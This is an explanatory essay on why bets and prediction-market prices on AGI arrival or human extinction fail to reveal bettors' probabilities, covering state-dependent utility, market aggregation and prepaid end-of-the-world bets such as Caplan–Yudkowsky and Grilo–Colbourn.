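# Bets and forecast payments on technology arrival and catastrophe: how the outcome changes what the payment is worth

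## How can an outcome change what a bet on it is worth?

Economists and forecasters often treat the odds a person accepts on a bet as a measure of what that person believes. But some bets are on events that would change what the winnings are worth, such as human extinction or the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people). After such an event, money may be useless, plentiful, scarcer than before or impossible to collect. The odds someone accepts can therefore differ greatly from the probability they assign to the event.

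Suppose Ruth and Karl both put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 at 50%. Each is offered a bet that gains them $1,000 if AGI arrives in time and loses them $1,000 if it doesn't. Both refuse, even when the winning side pays an extra $10. On the usual account, they should be indifferent to the original bet and accept the one with the extra $10. Ruth expects AGI to kill everyone before anyone can settle the bet, so she would be risking $1,000 for winnings she could never spend. Karl expects AGI to make ordinary people very rich, and he reckons that another $1,000 would then do him about a tenth of the good it would do him without AGI. To him, the bet is like an even chance of gaining $100 or losing $1,000. Both would accept the opposite side at once. Their choices are not mistakes, but they make Ruth and Karl look like sceptics about AGI.

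### Why people read prices as probabilities

A bet is an agreement that one person will pay another depending on what happens. The odds are the ratio between the sums the two sides risk, and settlement is when somebody establishes the outcome and the loser pays. Exchanges sell bets as contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who buys one for 40 cents risks 40 cents to gain 60.

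Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, study such contracts on Kalshi, the largest federally regulated prediction market in the United States. In July 2025, a contract that paid if the US central bank's interest rate was above 4% after its December meeting last traded at 40 cents, and the contract for a rate above 4.25% last traded at 22 cents. The researchers subtract the second price from the first to infer an 18% chance that the rate would land in between.

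A trader who thinks an event has a 50% chance expects a contract that pays $1 if it happens to return 50 cents on average, so she buys below that price and sells above it. When traders disagree, the price settles where the buyers want as many contracts as the sellers will supply. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) show in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* that this price equals the traders' average belief exactly if each trader's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of their wealth (a common way to model dislike of risk) and the rich hold the same spread of beliefs as the poor. Under other standard attitudes to risk, the price is usually within about a percentage point of the average belief, as long as beliefs don't differ too widely.

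But they also assume that the event affects traders' wealth only through the market itself, which means a dollar has to be worth the same to a trader whether or not the event happens. This is close to true for many contracts. Wolfers and Zitzewitz use the example of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election, which traded at 55 cents on the eve of the 2004 vote. Most people's use for a dollar didn't depend much on who won.

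Bets can fail to reveal beliefs even about an election. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) imagines a local expert who expects a certain candidate to win but thinks his victory would be such a disaster that she wouldn't care about any money she received afterwards. She therefore won't bet on him, and a foreigner who tried to infer the likely result from her bets would reach the wrong conclusion.

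### What a dollar is worth if the event happens

The *marginal utility of money* is how much one more dollar benefits a person in a given situation. A person has *state-dependent utility* if the same sum is worth more or less to them depending on what has happened. The *value ratio*, *k*, measures this for a particular event. It is the marginal utility of money if the event happens, divided by the marginal utility if it does not. Ruth's *k* for AGI is 0 and Karl's is about 0.1. If the event does not change what a dollar is worth to someone, their *k* is 1.

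A *stake* is anything a forecaster gains or loses from the event itself, apart from the payment for the forecast. Karl's future riches and Ruth's life are both stakes. Having a stake is different from having a low k. Someone can dread an event but need a dollar just as much after it, and then the dread doesn't change how they bet.

The standard example is a medical one from *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987). Savage, a statistician, had shown how to derive a person's probabilities from their choices among bets. In the example, a Mr. Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In Baccelli's retelling, Mr. Smith may himself be a surgeon, so his opinion is worth having, and a decision theorist tries to discover it by offering him bets. Suppose he privately thinks the chances are even. If nothing would matter to him after her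 death, his k for her death is 0, so he bets everything on her survival, and the theorist, following Savage, concludes that he thinks her death impossible. If he would carry on but enjoy every dollar half as much, his k is 1/2, and the theorist concludes that he thinks survival twice as likely as death.

Baccelli also describes a husband who would become more cautious with money if his wife died. His k changes with the sums involved, so his bets can't be read as statements of likelihood. He gives his wife's death a 50% chance, and he gives a 10% chance to another event that can occur only if she lives. He would rather bet on the 10% event when the prize is $100, but on her death when the prize is $9.

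Savage's axioms are the usual test of whether such choices are rational. The devastated husband and the one who enjoys money half as much satisfy all of them. The cautious husband violates the one that requires a person to rank events in the same order whatever the prize. Baccelli argues that this axiom serves the measuring technique and isn't a requirement of rationality. That seems right, because a person can reasonably feel differently about risk as a husband than as a widower.

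An outsider who sees only someone's bets can therefore learn the product of a probability and the worth of money, but not either one separately. A man who thinks his wife has an even chance of dying, and whose k is 1/2, bets exactly like a man who thinks his wife has a one in three chance of dying and whose k is 1. Similarly, Ruth bets exactly like someone who is certain that AGI won't arrive.

Financial economists call a probability derived from a market price "risk-neutral", and Diercks and colleagues warn that it is not the actual probability of the event. It mixes how likely the event is with how badly people will need resources if it happens. The Minneapolis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, publishes estimates of this kind, derived mostly from option prices. Its *Current and Historical Market-Based Probabilities* treats the mixture as an advantage, since a policymaker weighing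 costs in one future against benefits in another wants to know how badly people will need resources in each. But someone who wants to know whether AGI is coming needs the two parts separately.

### Four ways the event affects the payment

*The winner may be dead, or have no use for the money.* The economist Garett Jones wrote on Econlib (2012) that if a doomsayer turns out to be right, nobody will be able to reward him for it. Bryan Caplan, another economist, had bet against the end of the world in a prepaid bet, in which the person who doubts the catastrophe pays at once and gets the money back with a premium if it does not happen. He remarked on Econlib (2017) that he would have taken the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he could not collect in any of those cases. Winnings can also be of little use to survivors if they wanted the money for something that is no longer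 possible. For example, a donor who saves to fund work on preventing an AI catastrophe has little use for winnings that arrive after one.

*The outcome may make the winner so much richer or poorer that a dollar matters less or more to them.* The Minneapolis Fed gives the example of a deep recession and an equally likely boom, where people value resources more in the recession. For the same reason, a homeowner buys fire insurance at a price above the average payout. She is in effect betting on a fire at poor odds, but nobody infers that she overestimates the risk. Karl is in the opposite position. A translator who expects AGI to end her trade is like the homeowner, and might well bet on AGI at worse odds than her own estimate justifies.

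*The loser, the court or the platform may be unable to pay.* A dollar may be as useful as ever after the event, but the winner doesn't receive it. If only half of all winners could collect, a contract that promises $1 would pay 50 cents on average, and a careful buyer would discount it just as if her k were 1/2. The causes of non-payment can be ordinary. Jones, in his Econlib post, thought the obstacle for most prophets of doom was their own trustworthiness, because the other side has to believe they will pay if the world carries on. One reader of the forum post *Betting on bad futures* added that a person who truly expects the end will have spent everything by the date. Collateral helps with non-payment, but not with Ruth's problem, which is that she can't spend the money even if it is sure to reach her.

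*The bettor cannot use the money until settlement.* If a safe account pays 4% a year, a dollar that arrives in ten years costs about 68 cents today. A contract that pays a dollar in ten years if an event with a 50% chance happens is then worth about 34 cents to a trader with no other stake in the event. A contract that pays if the event does *not* happen is worth the same. Because the delay lowers both prices by the same proportion, it can be corrected for by dividing the contract's price by the price of a sure dollar at the same date. The result is the *normalised price*, which here is 34/68, or 50%. This correction does not remove the other three effects.

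Delay can still be the main factor in what a bet is worth. Caplan stood to turn $100 into $200 after inflation. On Econlib he described this as primarily a bet that interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year after inflation, since at that rate he could have doubled his money without betting. Ruth would lose more than interest, because she thinks the years before AGI may be the only ones in which she can spend money, and a long bet ties up her money during those years.

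### Extinction, survivable catastrophe and abundance

Extinction is the simplest case. Everyone's k is 0, whatever their tastes or wealth, and no court or platform survives to pay anyone. A contract that pays $1 after human extinction is therefore worth nothing to a buyer who plans to keep it, whether the chance of extinction is one in a million or one in two. She might hope to resell it at a higher price once people become more frightened, but the next buyer faces the same problem, and the last buyer will have no one to sell it to.

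A catastrophe that people survive can make a bet on it worth more or less. Survivors are poorer and need money more, which raises k above 1 and makes the bet attractive as insurance. But the disaster may also bankrupt the other side of the bet, close the exchange or destroy the currency. Jones's list of catastrophes includes the United States defaulting on its debts or inflating them away, and a person who wins a bet on that outcome and is paid in dollars gains little. The two effects can cancel. If a dollar is worth twice as much after the disaster but winners have only an even chance of being paid, the odds a person accepts happen to match their belief. One can't tell which way the odds are distorted without knowing how the contract pays.

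When a technology brings abundance, most people are alive and solvent, and growth lowers k by making them better off. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who study what interest rates imply about advanced AI, separate this case from extinction because people who expect fast growth expect to be alive and richer, while extinction leaves no one to use any savings. If everyone grew richer together, bets would understate the chance of the technology. But a further dollar may hardly matter to those who own the right shares and may matter more than before to those whose wages collapse, so two people in the same abundant economy can have a k on opposite sides of 1.

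People associate AGI with all three outcomes, so a bettor's k for "AGI by 2035" is an average over what she thinks would follow. To take invented numbers, suppose she believes AGI would bring a 20% chance of extinction, a 60% chance of abundance in which a dollar is worth half as much to her, and a 20% chance of hardship in which it is worth twice as much. Her k is 0 + 0.3 + 0.4, or 0.7. The odds she will accept on *when* AGI arrives therefore also depend on whether she thinks it will go well, and two people who expect it on the same date can accept quite different odds.

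When two strangers bet on Saturday's football match, the result changes almost nothing about what the payment is worth to them. Whoever wins, both will be alive and about as rich as before, and neither has money in the clubs. The loser can pay, and the winner waits only a day or two. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) shows that, for several ways of paying people to report probabilities, the probability a person reports approaches the one they believe as the payments shrink towards zero, provided they have no other stake in the event. The payments need to be small because even someone with no other stake becomes cautious when a bet is large enough to change their wealth. If the person does have another stake, shrinking the payments doesn't remove the distortion, so Ruth would turn down a one-dollar bet on AGI for the same reason she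 turned down the thousand-dollar one.

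## How far can betting odds depart from the bettor's probability?

Karl gives AGI by the end of 2035 a 50% chance, but he would pay only about 9 cents for a contract that returns $1 if it arrives by then. The short calculation behind that figure works for anyone making a small bet, whatever probability they give the event and however they expect it to affect them.

### From a belief to a price

A bettor assigns an event probability *p* and is indifferent to betting on it at a normalised price *q*. She buys a claim that pays $1 if the event happens, and she pays *q* dollars for it on the settlement date so that interest doesn't affect the calculation. She gains 1 − *q* dollars if the event happens and loses *q* dollars if it doesn't.

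Let a dollar do her one unit of good if the event does not happen. It then does her *k* units of good if the event happens. Her expected gain is *p* × *k* × (1 − *q*), and her expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *q*. She is indifferent when the two are equal:

*pk*(1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*)*q*

Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) gives

*q* / (1 − *q*) = *k* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

The odds she accepts are the odds she believes, multiplied by *k*. Solving for the price gives

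*q* = *pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*)

The numerator is what the claim is worth to her, and the denominator is what a sure dollar is worth to her, since she may receive that dollar in either situation. When *k* is 1, the price equals her probability. For Karl, the price is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%.

Karl's *k* of 0.1 was a guess, but economists have a standard way to calculate it from consumption, meaning what a person spends on living. They usually assume that the marginal utility of money is 1/*c*^γ, where *c* is consumption and γ (gamma) measures how strongly the person dislikes risk. Doubling someone's consumption then halves the value of a further dollar if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2 or an eighth if γ is 3. It follows that

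*k* = (consumption without the event / consumption with it)^γ

If Karl expects AGI to raise his consumption tenfold and his γ is 1, his *k* is 0.1, as he guessed. If his γ is 2, his *k* is 0.01 and he will pay only 1 cent for a contract on an event he thinks is 50% likely.

A catastrophe can push the price the other way. Suppose a woman sees a 5% chance of a catastrophe that she would survive with half her present consumption, and her γ is 3. Her *k* is then 8, and she will pay 0.4/1.35, or about 30 cents, for a dollar if it happens. Someone who took that price as her probability would overestimate it by a factor of about six. If the catastrophe is extinction, *k* is 0, so the price is 0 for any probability below 1.

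| Belief | *k* = 0 | *k* = 0.01 | *k* = 0.1 | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.6% | 5% | 9.5% | 30% |
| 50% | 0% | 1% | 9% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 89% |
| 90% | 0% | 8% | 47% | 82% | 90% | 95% | 99% |

For a given *k*, the gap in percentage points is widest when the belief is 1/(1 + √*k*). This is a belief of 76% and a price of 24% when *k* is 0.1, and a belief of 91% and a price of 9% when *k* is 0.01. For unlikely events the gap in points is small, but the price is still roughly *k* times the belief.

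The answer depends heavily on γ, which nobody knows precisely. Wolfers and Zitzewitz estimated it by finding the value that best reconciles people's stated beliefs with market prices. A γ of 5 fitted best for forecasts from a free contest in which about 1,320 players per game gave the chance of each American football team winning. For a consumer survey about the stock market, 1 or 2 fitted best. They don't regard either estimate as robust, and both concern how people trade, which may not match how much a person values a dollar after growing ten times richer. But if γ were 5, a tenfold rise in consumption would turn a belief of 50% into a price of 0.001%.

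When a bettor averages *k* over several possible outcomes, the bad ones can dominate the average. Suppose someone with a γ of 2 thinks AGI is equally likely to multiply her consumption by ten or to halve it. On average, she expects AGI to make her more than five times as rich. But a dollar would be worth a hundredth as much to her in the good case and four times as much in the bad one, so her *k* is about 2. If she gives AGI a 50% chance, she will pay up to 67 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it arrives.

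### From a price back to a belief

Turning the formula round gives the belief behind a price:

*p* = *q* / (*q* + *k*(1 − *q*))

An analyst who assumes that a dollar is worth the same whether or not AGI arrives (*k* = 1) would read Karl's price of 9.1 cents as a 9% chance of AGI. One who assumes *k* = 0.1 would get 50%, which is Karl's actual probability. A third, who agrees that consumption will rise tenfold but thinks γ is 2, would get 91%. If *k* is 0, it is impossible to work out the bettor's probability from the price.

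Even a rough idea of *k* puts a limit on the bettor's probability, though. Her price is a lower limit if the event can only make her money less valuable, and an upper limit if it can only make her money more valuable.

Changes in price can also be more informative than the price itself. As long as *k* stays the same, a doubling of the accepted odds means a doubling of the believed odds, so if Karl's price rises from 9.1 cents to 16.7, his belief has risen from 50% to 67%. But news about AGI often concerns its effects as well as its timing. If Karl reads something that persuades him AGI will make him less rich than he had hoped, his price rises even though he hasn't changed his mind about when AGI will arrive.

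### Why a smaller bet does not help

The size of the claim doesn't appear in the formula because halving the claim halves both the expected gain and the expected loss, which leaves the break-even price unchanged.

Small bets do remove caution about losing a lot of money. Imagine a woman with $100,000, a γ of 1 and no stake in AGI, who gives it a 50% chance. She will offer at most 44 cents per dollar of payout for a claim that pays $50,000, because losing would hurt her more than winning would help, but she will offer 49.9 cents for a claim that pays $1,000. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) credits the economist Kenneth Arrow with the general point that a cautious trader with no other stake will still take a small amount of any bet that makes money on average.

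Suppose Karl still expects to have $100,000 without AGI, but $1 million with it. He will offer 8.7 cents per dollar for the large claim and 9.1 cents for the small one. Shrinking the bet removes his caution about the bet itself, but nearly all of the gap between his price and his probability comes from how rich he expects AGI to make him, which doesn't depend on the size of the bet.

Bruno de Finetti, who helped to found the theory of probability as personal belief, hoped that keeping payments small would be enough to make an expert's stated probability match their belief, an assumption he called the "hypothesis of rigidity". Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, showed that the expert's fortune, apart from the forecast payments, must also be independent of the event. A meteorologist forecasting rain usually meets this condition, but a farmer whose income depends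 on rain doesn't. It is hard to think of anyone who meets it for AGI. The condition also has to cover more than wealth. Mr. Smith's bank balance may be the same whether or not his wife survives, but he enjoys money less without her.

One way of asking for a probability avoids the problem of caution without needing small sums. The expert chooses between a prize if the event happens and the same prize if a red ball is drawn from an urn, and the questioner varies the share of red balls until the expert is indifferent. Kadane and colleagues show that this recovers the expert's belief whatever his attitude to risk, but only if he has no other stake in the event. Karl's answer would still be about 9%, even for a small prize, because the urn might pay him in a world without AGI, where money does him ten times as much good, and so a small share of red balls is enough to make him prefer it.

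### One set of choices, several probabilities

All of this assumes that somebody knows *k*. Watching more of Karl's choices may not reveal it, as *State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1990) explains. Savage's method, like several others, yields a single probability for each event only after the theorist has decided which prizes have the same value whatever happens, and a different decision can give a different probability.

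In their example, a woman knows that a dollar will be worth 100, 125 or 150 yen, depending on which of three things happens. She is indifferent between three tickets, one for each exchange rate, that each pay $1 if that rate occurs. If a dollar is worth the same to her in every case, she must think the three cases equally likely, at 33.3% each.

But a dollar is worth 100 yen at the first rate, 125 at the second and 150 at the third, so she is also indifferent between three tickets that each pay that number of yen if the corresponding rate occurs. An observer who assumes that a *yen* has constant value to her will infer that she accepts a smaller prize at the first rate because she thinks that rate is more likely. He will calculate probabilities of 40.5%, 32.4% and 27.0% for the three rates. Both observers' theories fit the same choices perfectly.

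If the observer offers her both currencies at once, she will prefer 125 yen to a dollar at the first rate and a dollar to 125 yen at the third. This proves that at least one currency changes in value to her, but not which one. She may know which and be willing to tell, but the observer would then be relying on her word, which the bets were meant to avoid.

Karl's odds can also be read in two ways. Suppose a voucher is worth $10 if AGI has arrived and $1 if it hasn't. By his own account, the voucher does him the same good either way, and he would accept even odds on AGI if bets were made in vouchers. In dollars, he accepts odds of ten to one against. An observer has to choose between dollars and vouchers before inferring what Karl believes. Changing what a contract pays in can therefore help only if one knows how the new payment's value depends on the event.

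The Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and de Finetti, gives people a good reason to have odds that obey the rules of probability. Someone who will pay 60 cents for a dollar if AGI arrives and another 60 cents for a dollar if it doesn't will spend $1.20 to get $1 back. But the argument doesn't show that a person's odds are their degrees of belief, because odds can obey the rules of probability and still include *k*.

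No bookmaker can make a certain profit from Karl, who values the two contracts at 9 cents and 91 cents, or from Ruth, who values them at nothing and a dollar. The same is true of the woman with the tickets, because her dollar odds and her yen odds each add up to 100%, and nobody can exploit the difference between them as long as she changes money today at about 121.6 yen to the dollar.

### What a market price shows when traders differ

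On an exchange, Karl's odds are only one influence on the price, and traders who don't share his expectations might correct it. How well they can do so depends on their money and their willingness to take risks as much as on what they know.

Even when nobody has a stake in the outcome beyond the bet itself, the price need not be the average belief. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2005) considered traders who care only about their expected winnings and put a fixed budget on whichever side looks cheap. When a contract costs a third of a dollar, a dollar buys three contracts on the event but only one and a half against it. Every contract needs someone on each side, so the market balances when a third of the money backs the event. An observer can infer what share of the money belongs to people whose belief is above the price, but not how far above, so the average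 belief could be anywhere from 11% to 56%.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz regard this as the worst case, since real traders rarely bet everything on a slight disagreement. In their logarithmic case, where γ is 1, the price equals the average belief. Traders bet in proportion to how far they disagree with the price, and richer traders count for more. Gjerstad (2005), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, reached that result independently. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also compared the 55-cent price of the Bush contract with polls in which 62% of the public thought him the likelier winner. They tried several distributions of beliefs and several attitudes to risk, and every combination that fitted both facts had an average belief between 54% and 59%.

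So Manski's wide range is probably not a serious worry for an election. But these results all depend on money being worth the same to traders whether or not the event happens. Pennock and Wellman (2013) state this as their first assumption in *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market*. In their main case, the market odds are a geometric average of the traders' believed odds, with more weight on traders who tolerate more risk. If each trader instead has a *k*, their method gives that average multiplied by the geometric average of the *k*s, weighted the same way. For example, if everyone puts AGI at 50%, and half of the market's risk tolerance belongs to traders with a *k* of 1 and half to traders with a *k* of 0.1, the price is 24 cents.

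The price also leaves out the beliefs of people who don't trade. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) finds large differences between traders and voters in election markets on every characteristic it measures. A contract on AGI probably selects traders by both belief and *k*, since people like Ruth have little reason to lock up money until 2035.

An observer also cannot learn traders' beliefs by offering them small bets outside the market. A woman with $100,000, a γ of 1 and no stake in AGI thinks it has an 80% chance of arriving, and the contract costs 50 cents. She buys until she would have $160,000 if AGI arrives and $40,000 if it doesn't. An extra dollar is then worth a quarter as much to her with AGI as without it, so her *k* has fallen to 0.25, and the formula gives 0.2/0.4, or 50%. Her contracts are now a stake in AGI, so the odds she would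 accept on any further small bet match the market's price instead of her belief.

*How far can unaffected traders correct the price?* Suppose that half of the money on an exchange belongs to people like Karl and half to people with no stake in AGI. Everyone thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving and has a γ of 1, and the exchange makes sellers deposit the full amount they might owe. The Karls will sell at any price above 9 cents, so they deposit everything they have. The others buy, but the price settles at 25 cents. At that price a buyer doubles the money she puts in, on average, but she already has a third of her wealth in the contract. She won't buy more because she has an even chance of losing everything she put in. The price would reach 49 cents only if people with no stake held 98% of the money.

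Markets can remove ordinary mistakes more easily. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), a study of markets on whether people will meet their own goals, notes that election prices stay accurate although many traders favour their own candidate, because other traders profit by taking the opposite side. It also notes that this correction can be slow. On Manifold, a play-money exchange, trades placed at random moved prices for weeks, and the effect was larger where there were fewer traders. Karl, however, will go on selling after he has understood the formula, because he isn't making a mistake that he could learn from.

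Professional traders often correct a price by buying the underpriced asset and offsetting the risk with another one, but that is difficult here. *Historical Developments in Probability Measures for Asset Pricing* (2026) lists AI risk among the risks that traders can often offset only in part, so the prices of other assets don't determine a single correct price for the contract. *Toward Black Scholes for Prediction Markets* (2025) adds that dealers in event contracts face the most danger just before settlement, when a price can jump to zero or a dollar and they have nothing to hedge with.

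Traders can still remove much of the distortion if the event hurts some of them and helps others. Suppose everyone has $100,000 without AGI. With it, half of them would have $150,000 and the other half $50,000. Everyone puts the chance of AGI at 50% and has a γ of 1. Before trading, the future winners value the contract at 40 cents and the future losers at 67 cents. At a price of 50 cents, each loser buys 50,000 contracts from a winner. The losers then have $75,000 whether or not AGI arrives, and the winners have $125,000. Everyone's *k* is now 1 and the price equals their shared belief, because AGI would only move money between the two groups and the contracts offset that transfer.

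If AGI would make all the traders ten times richer, they all value the contract at 9 cents, and nobody wants to buy or sell at that price. They wouldn't trade on a disaster that halves everyone's consumption either, since whoever sold insurance against it would have to pay out when they were poor themselves. More traders or more money wouldn't help unless the event would leave the new traders unaffected.

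## Can anyone bet on human extinction?

Ruth would pay nothing for an ordinary bet on extinction, but she would bet on survival at almost any odds. Suppose she thinks humanity has a 99% chance of dying out by 2030, and someone offers her a bet in which she wins $1 if humanity survives and loses her house if it doesn't. She should accept, since nobody would be left to claim the house. Someone who thinks extinction is impossible would accept too. Both want the same side of the bet, so an observer can't learn from their choices how worried either of them is.

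In a prepaid bet on human extinction, the sceptic pays first and the pessimist repays him only if humanity survives. Both payments happen while people are alive to use the money, so the pessimist doesn't have to put a value on money in a world without people. She only has to decide whether having the money now is worth the risk of repaying more later.

### Where the idea came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for warning that AI could kill everyone, described an early version of such a bet in *The Apocalypse Bet* (2007). He imagined one person who expects an apocalypse in 2020 and another who expects it in 2030. The person who expects it in 2030 pays the other an ounce of gold every year from 2010 to 2020. If the world still exists then, the other pays back two ounces every year until 2030. Each payment comes back doubled after ten years, equivalent to about 7.2% annual interest.

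Yudkowsky hoped that a market in these contracts would produce a date for the apocalypse. The market couldn't distinguish one kind of apocalypse from another, because the payments would stop mattering after any of them, so he suggested asking the traders for their reasons. He also seems to have made a prepaid bet soon afterwards. A reader commenting on Caplan's blog recalls paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 in exchange for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds a superintelligent AI that doesn't share human values and the world survives it.

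In a 2012 Econlib post, Garett Jones replaced the yearly payments with a single payment each way and called the arrangement "uninsurance". The pessimist collects a premium, as an insurer does, but pays out only if the disaster doesn't happen. Jones compared this to the hole-in-one policies sold by Lloyd's of London, which also pay out on happy events. In his example, someone who expects US government bonds to be worthless in a dozen years takes $1 today. If he is wrong, he repays perhaps $2 with collateral or $4 without it, which amounts to interest of about 6% or 12% a year.

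### Three bets on AI and extinction

In January 2017, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that doesn't share human values ends the world before 1 January 2030. Under the terms, the world hasn't ended if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", so survivors in mines wouldn't count. Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world, though he probably couldn't collect the money. If Caplan dies, the money goes to his heirs. Yudkowsky's main heir takes on the debt only if they inherit more than $200 from him.

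Vasco Grilo, a donor who had moved from funding AI safety to animal welfare, describes a larger bet in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024). Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports the group, agreed to transfer €20,000 in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027. The sum rises with US consumer prices between April 2024 and December 2027. The money goes to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. If he dies or can't decide, it goes to the last organisation he named.

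Colbourn had also been trying to interest Caplan in a bet since at least the spring of 2024. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan 2026) announces a bet between them on the same terms as the Yudkowsky bet, but with larger sums. Caplan has paid $250, and Colbourn owes him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. Caplan considers this a much better deal than his first because he doubles his money in under four years. But he says people worried about AI should take the opposite view, because AI has advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected.

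None of the three bets has come due. Caplan later reposted the 2017 terms unchanged in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, and Grilo's post showed no changes in August 2026.

### The pessimist's break-even probability

Suppose the pessimist receives *X* dollars now and must repay *R* dollars after *T* years if humanity survives. She gives extinction before then a probability of *p*. Let *r* be the real interest rate she would want for waiting if she were sure to survive, so that a dollar now is worth as much to her as (1 + *r*)^*T* dollars at the end. The money she receives is then worth *X*(1 + *r*)^*T*. The repayment costs her *R*, but only with probability 1 − *p*. She breaks even when

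*X*(1 + *r*)^*T* = (1 − *p*)*R*

which gives

*p* = 1 − *X*(1 + *r*)^*T* / *R*

She gains on average if she thinks extinction is more likely than this. The sceptic who requires the same interest rate gains if he thinks his chance of losing his money, through extinction or because she doesn't pay, is lower than this. The value ratio *k* doesn't appear, because neither payment takes place after extinction.

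| Bet | Paid now | Repaid | Years | Break-even at *r* = 2% | Break-even at *r* = 7% | Rate at which break-even is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 | 35% | below zero | 5.5% |
| Grilo–Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.67 | 46% | 36% | 21% |
| Caplan–Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | under 4 | about 46% | about 35% | about 20% |

All three bets double the money, but the 2017 one is much harder to interpret because interest builds up over 13 years. At a real interest rate of 2%, Yudkowsky breaks even if he gives AI a 35% chance of ending the world by 2030. At 5%, the break-even chance falls to 6%, and at 5.5% it is zero, so even someone certain the world would survive would be content to take $100 and repay $200. This is why Caplan called it primarily a bet on interest rates.

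Yudkowsky's own account is another reason not to attribute the 35% to him. In a comment on Caplan's post, he explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one on a Go match and one on the US election, while Caplan had never lost a public bet. He asked Caplan to bet on the world's survival as a joke about exploiting both records, and said the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view about the odds.

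The 2024 bet matches a stated belief more closely. Colbourn told Grilo that AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of leading to doom. In the discussion that followed, he put humanity's chance of lasting more than five years at about 50%. Grilo understood Colbourn's median date for extinction to be a little after January 2028. That implies a probability of extinction slightly below 50% during the bet, while the break-even probability is 46% at 2% interest. Colbourn would have preferred a five-year bet but accepted the shorter one to get a first large bet agreed.

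### Is it only a loan?

In a comment on Caplan's post, the economist Scott Sumner suggested that, apart from the publicity, the 2017 bet was just a loan. A mortgage borrower wouldn't have to repay after the end of the world either.

A serious objection to the bet is that the pessimist may be able to borrow the money instead. Suppose a bank will lend her *X* dollars at a real interest rate of *b*. If humanity survives, she will owe the bank *X*(1 + *b*)^*T*, and if it doesn't, she will owe nothing. She should prefer the bet only if its repayment, *R*, is less than what she would owe the bank. Her probability of extinction doesn't affect this comparison, because she repays either debt only if humanity survives. Even a pessimist who is certain of doom should therefore refuse Caplan's offer if her bank charges less, and an optimist who needs cash should accept it if his bank charges more.

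Robin Hanson, another economist, had raised the problem in 2007. He argued that bets like Yudkowsky's would just reproduce interest rates, which already combine people's wish to have things sooner with their doubts about whether anyone will repay them. Yudkowsky hoped that a market made up of people who think about superintelligence might arrive at a different rate. He later added a note to his post conceding that Hanson was right. (Economists have since tried to extract beliefs about AI from interest rates across the whole economy, where the same two influences are mixed.)

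The odds can still be informative if the pessimist has no cheaper way to borrow. Zach Stein-Perlman, a commenter on Grilo's post, argued that whatever Colbourn believed about AI, he would have done better to take out a loan of 10,000 instead of betting, give the money to PauseAI and repay about 15,000 four years later. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income, despite his assets. He said he could borrow only against cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest, and that the rate could rise to 15% or more and he could lose the collateral.

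Those loans still look cheaper than the bet, which costs Colbourn 21% a year after inflation if he survives. Even if the loans' 10% and 15% rates were after inflation, he would owe between €14,200 and €16,700 in January 2028 instead of €20,000. His limited credit explains part of the price he accepted, but probably not all.

Colbourn's main other reason for betting was to signal how seriously he takes the danger, which a private loan wouldn't do. He wanted the sum to be large enough to attract attention, and he wanted opponents who dismiss the risk entirely, since a bet with a fellow donor made the point less forcefully. Some readers disliked this, and one argued that if people accept poor odds for publicity, bets become a worse guide to what they believe. Colbourn denied that the odds were poor for him, given his beliefs.

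His other reason was that he thought €10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than twice as much in 2028. This changes what *r* means in the formula. For someone who values early money that highly, *r* is above 21% and the break-even probability is below zero. Colbourn also expected his investments to more than double if humanity survived, which would be enough on its own to make the bet worth taking. His urgency about advocacy comes from his fear of AI, so the bet is evidence that he is alarmed, but an observer couldn't work out his probability from the terms.

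### Who guarantees the repayment?

A sceptic who pays first risks not getting his money back. Collateral would protect him, but it can remove the other party's benefit from the bet. Suppose Ruth has $2,000 in savings, and a sceptic offers her $1,000 now against $2,000 in 2030. If she locks up $2,000 as security, she has $1,000 to spend before the world ends, instead of the $2,000 she would have had without the bet. Stein-Perlman made this objection to Colbourn. He thought Colbourn would do better to give the money to PauseAI directly than to lock up twice as much to raise it.

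Colbourn answered that he planned to keep about half of his wealth for the long term anyway, because he thought humanity had about an even chance of getting through the next five years. Locking up that half would be much less of a sacrifice than locking up money he meant to spend. Collateral works best when the pessimist can use it but wouldn't sell it. A house can therefore be better security than savings, since, as a reader of Jones's Econlib post pointed out, the owner can go on living in it after borrowing against it.

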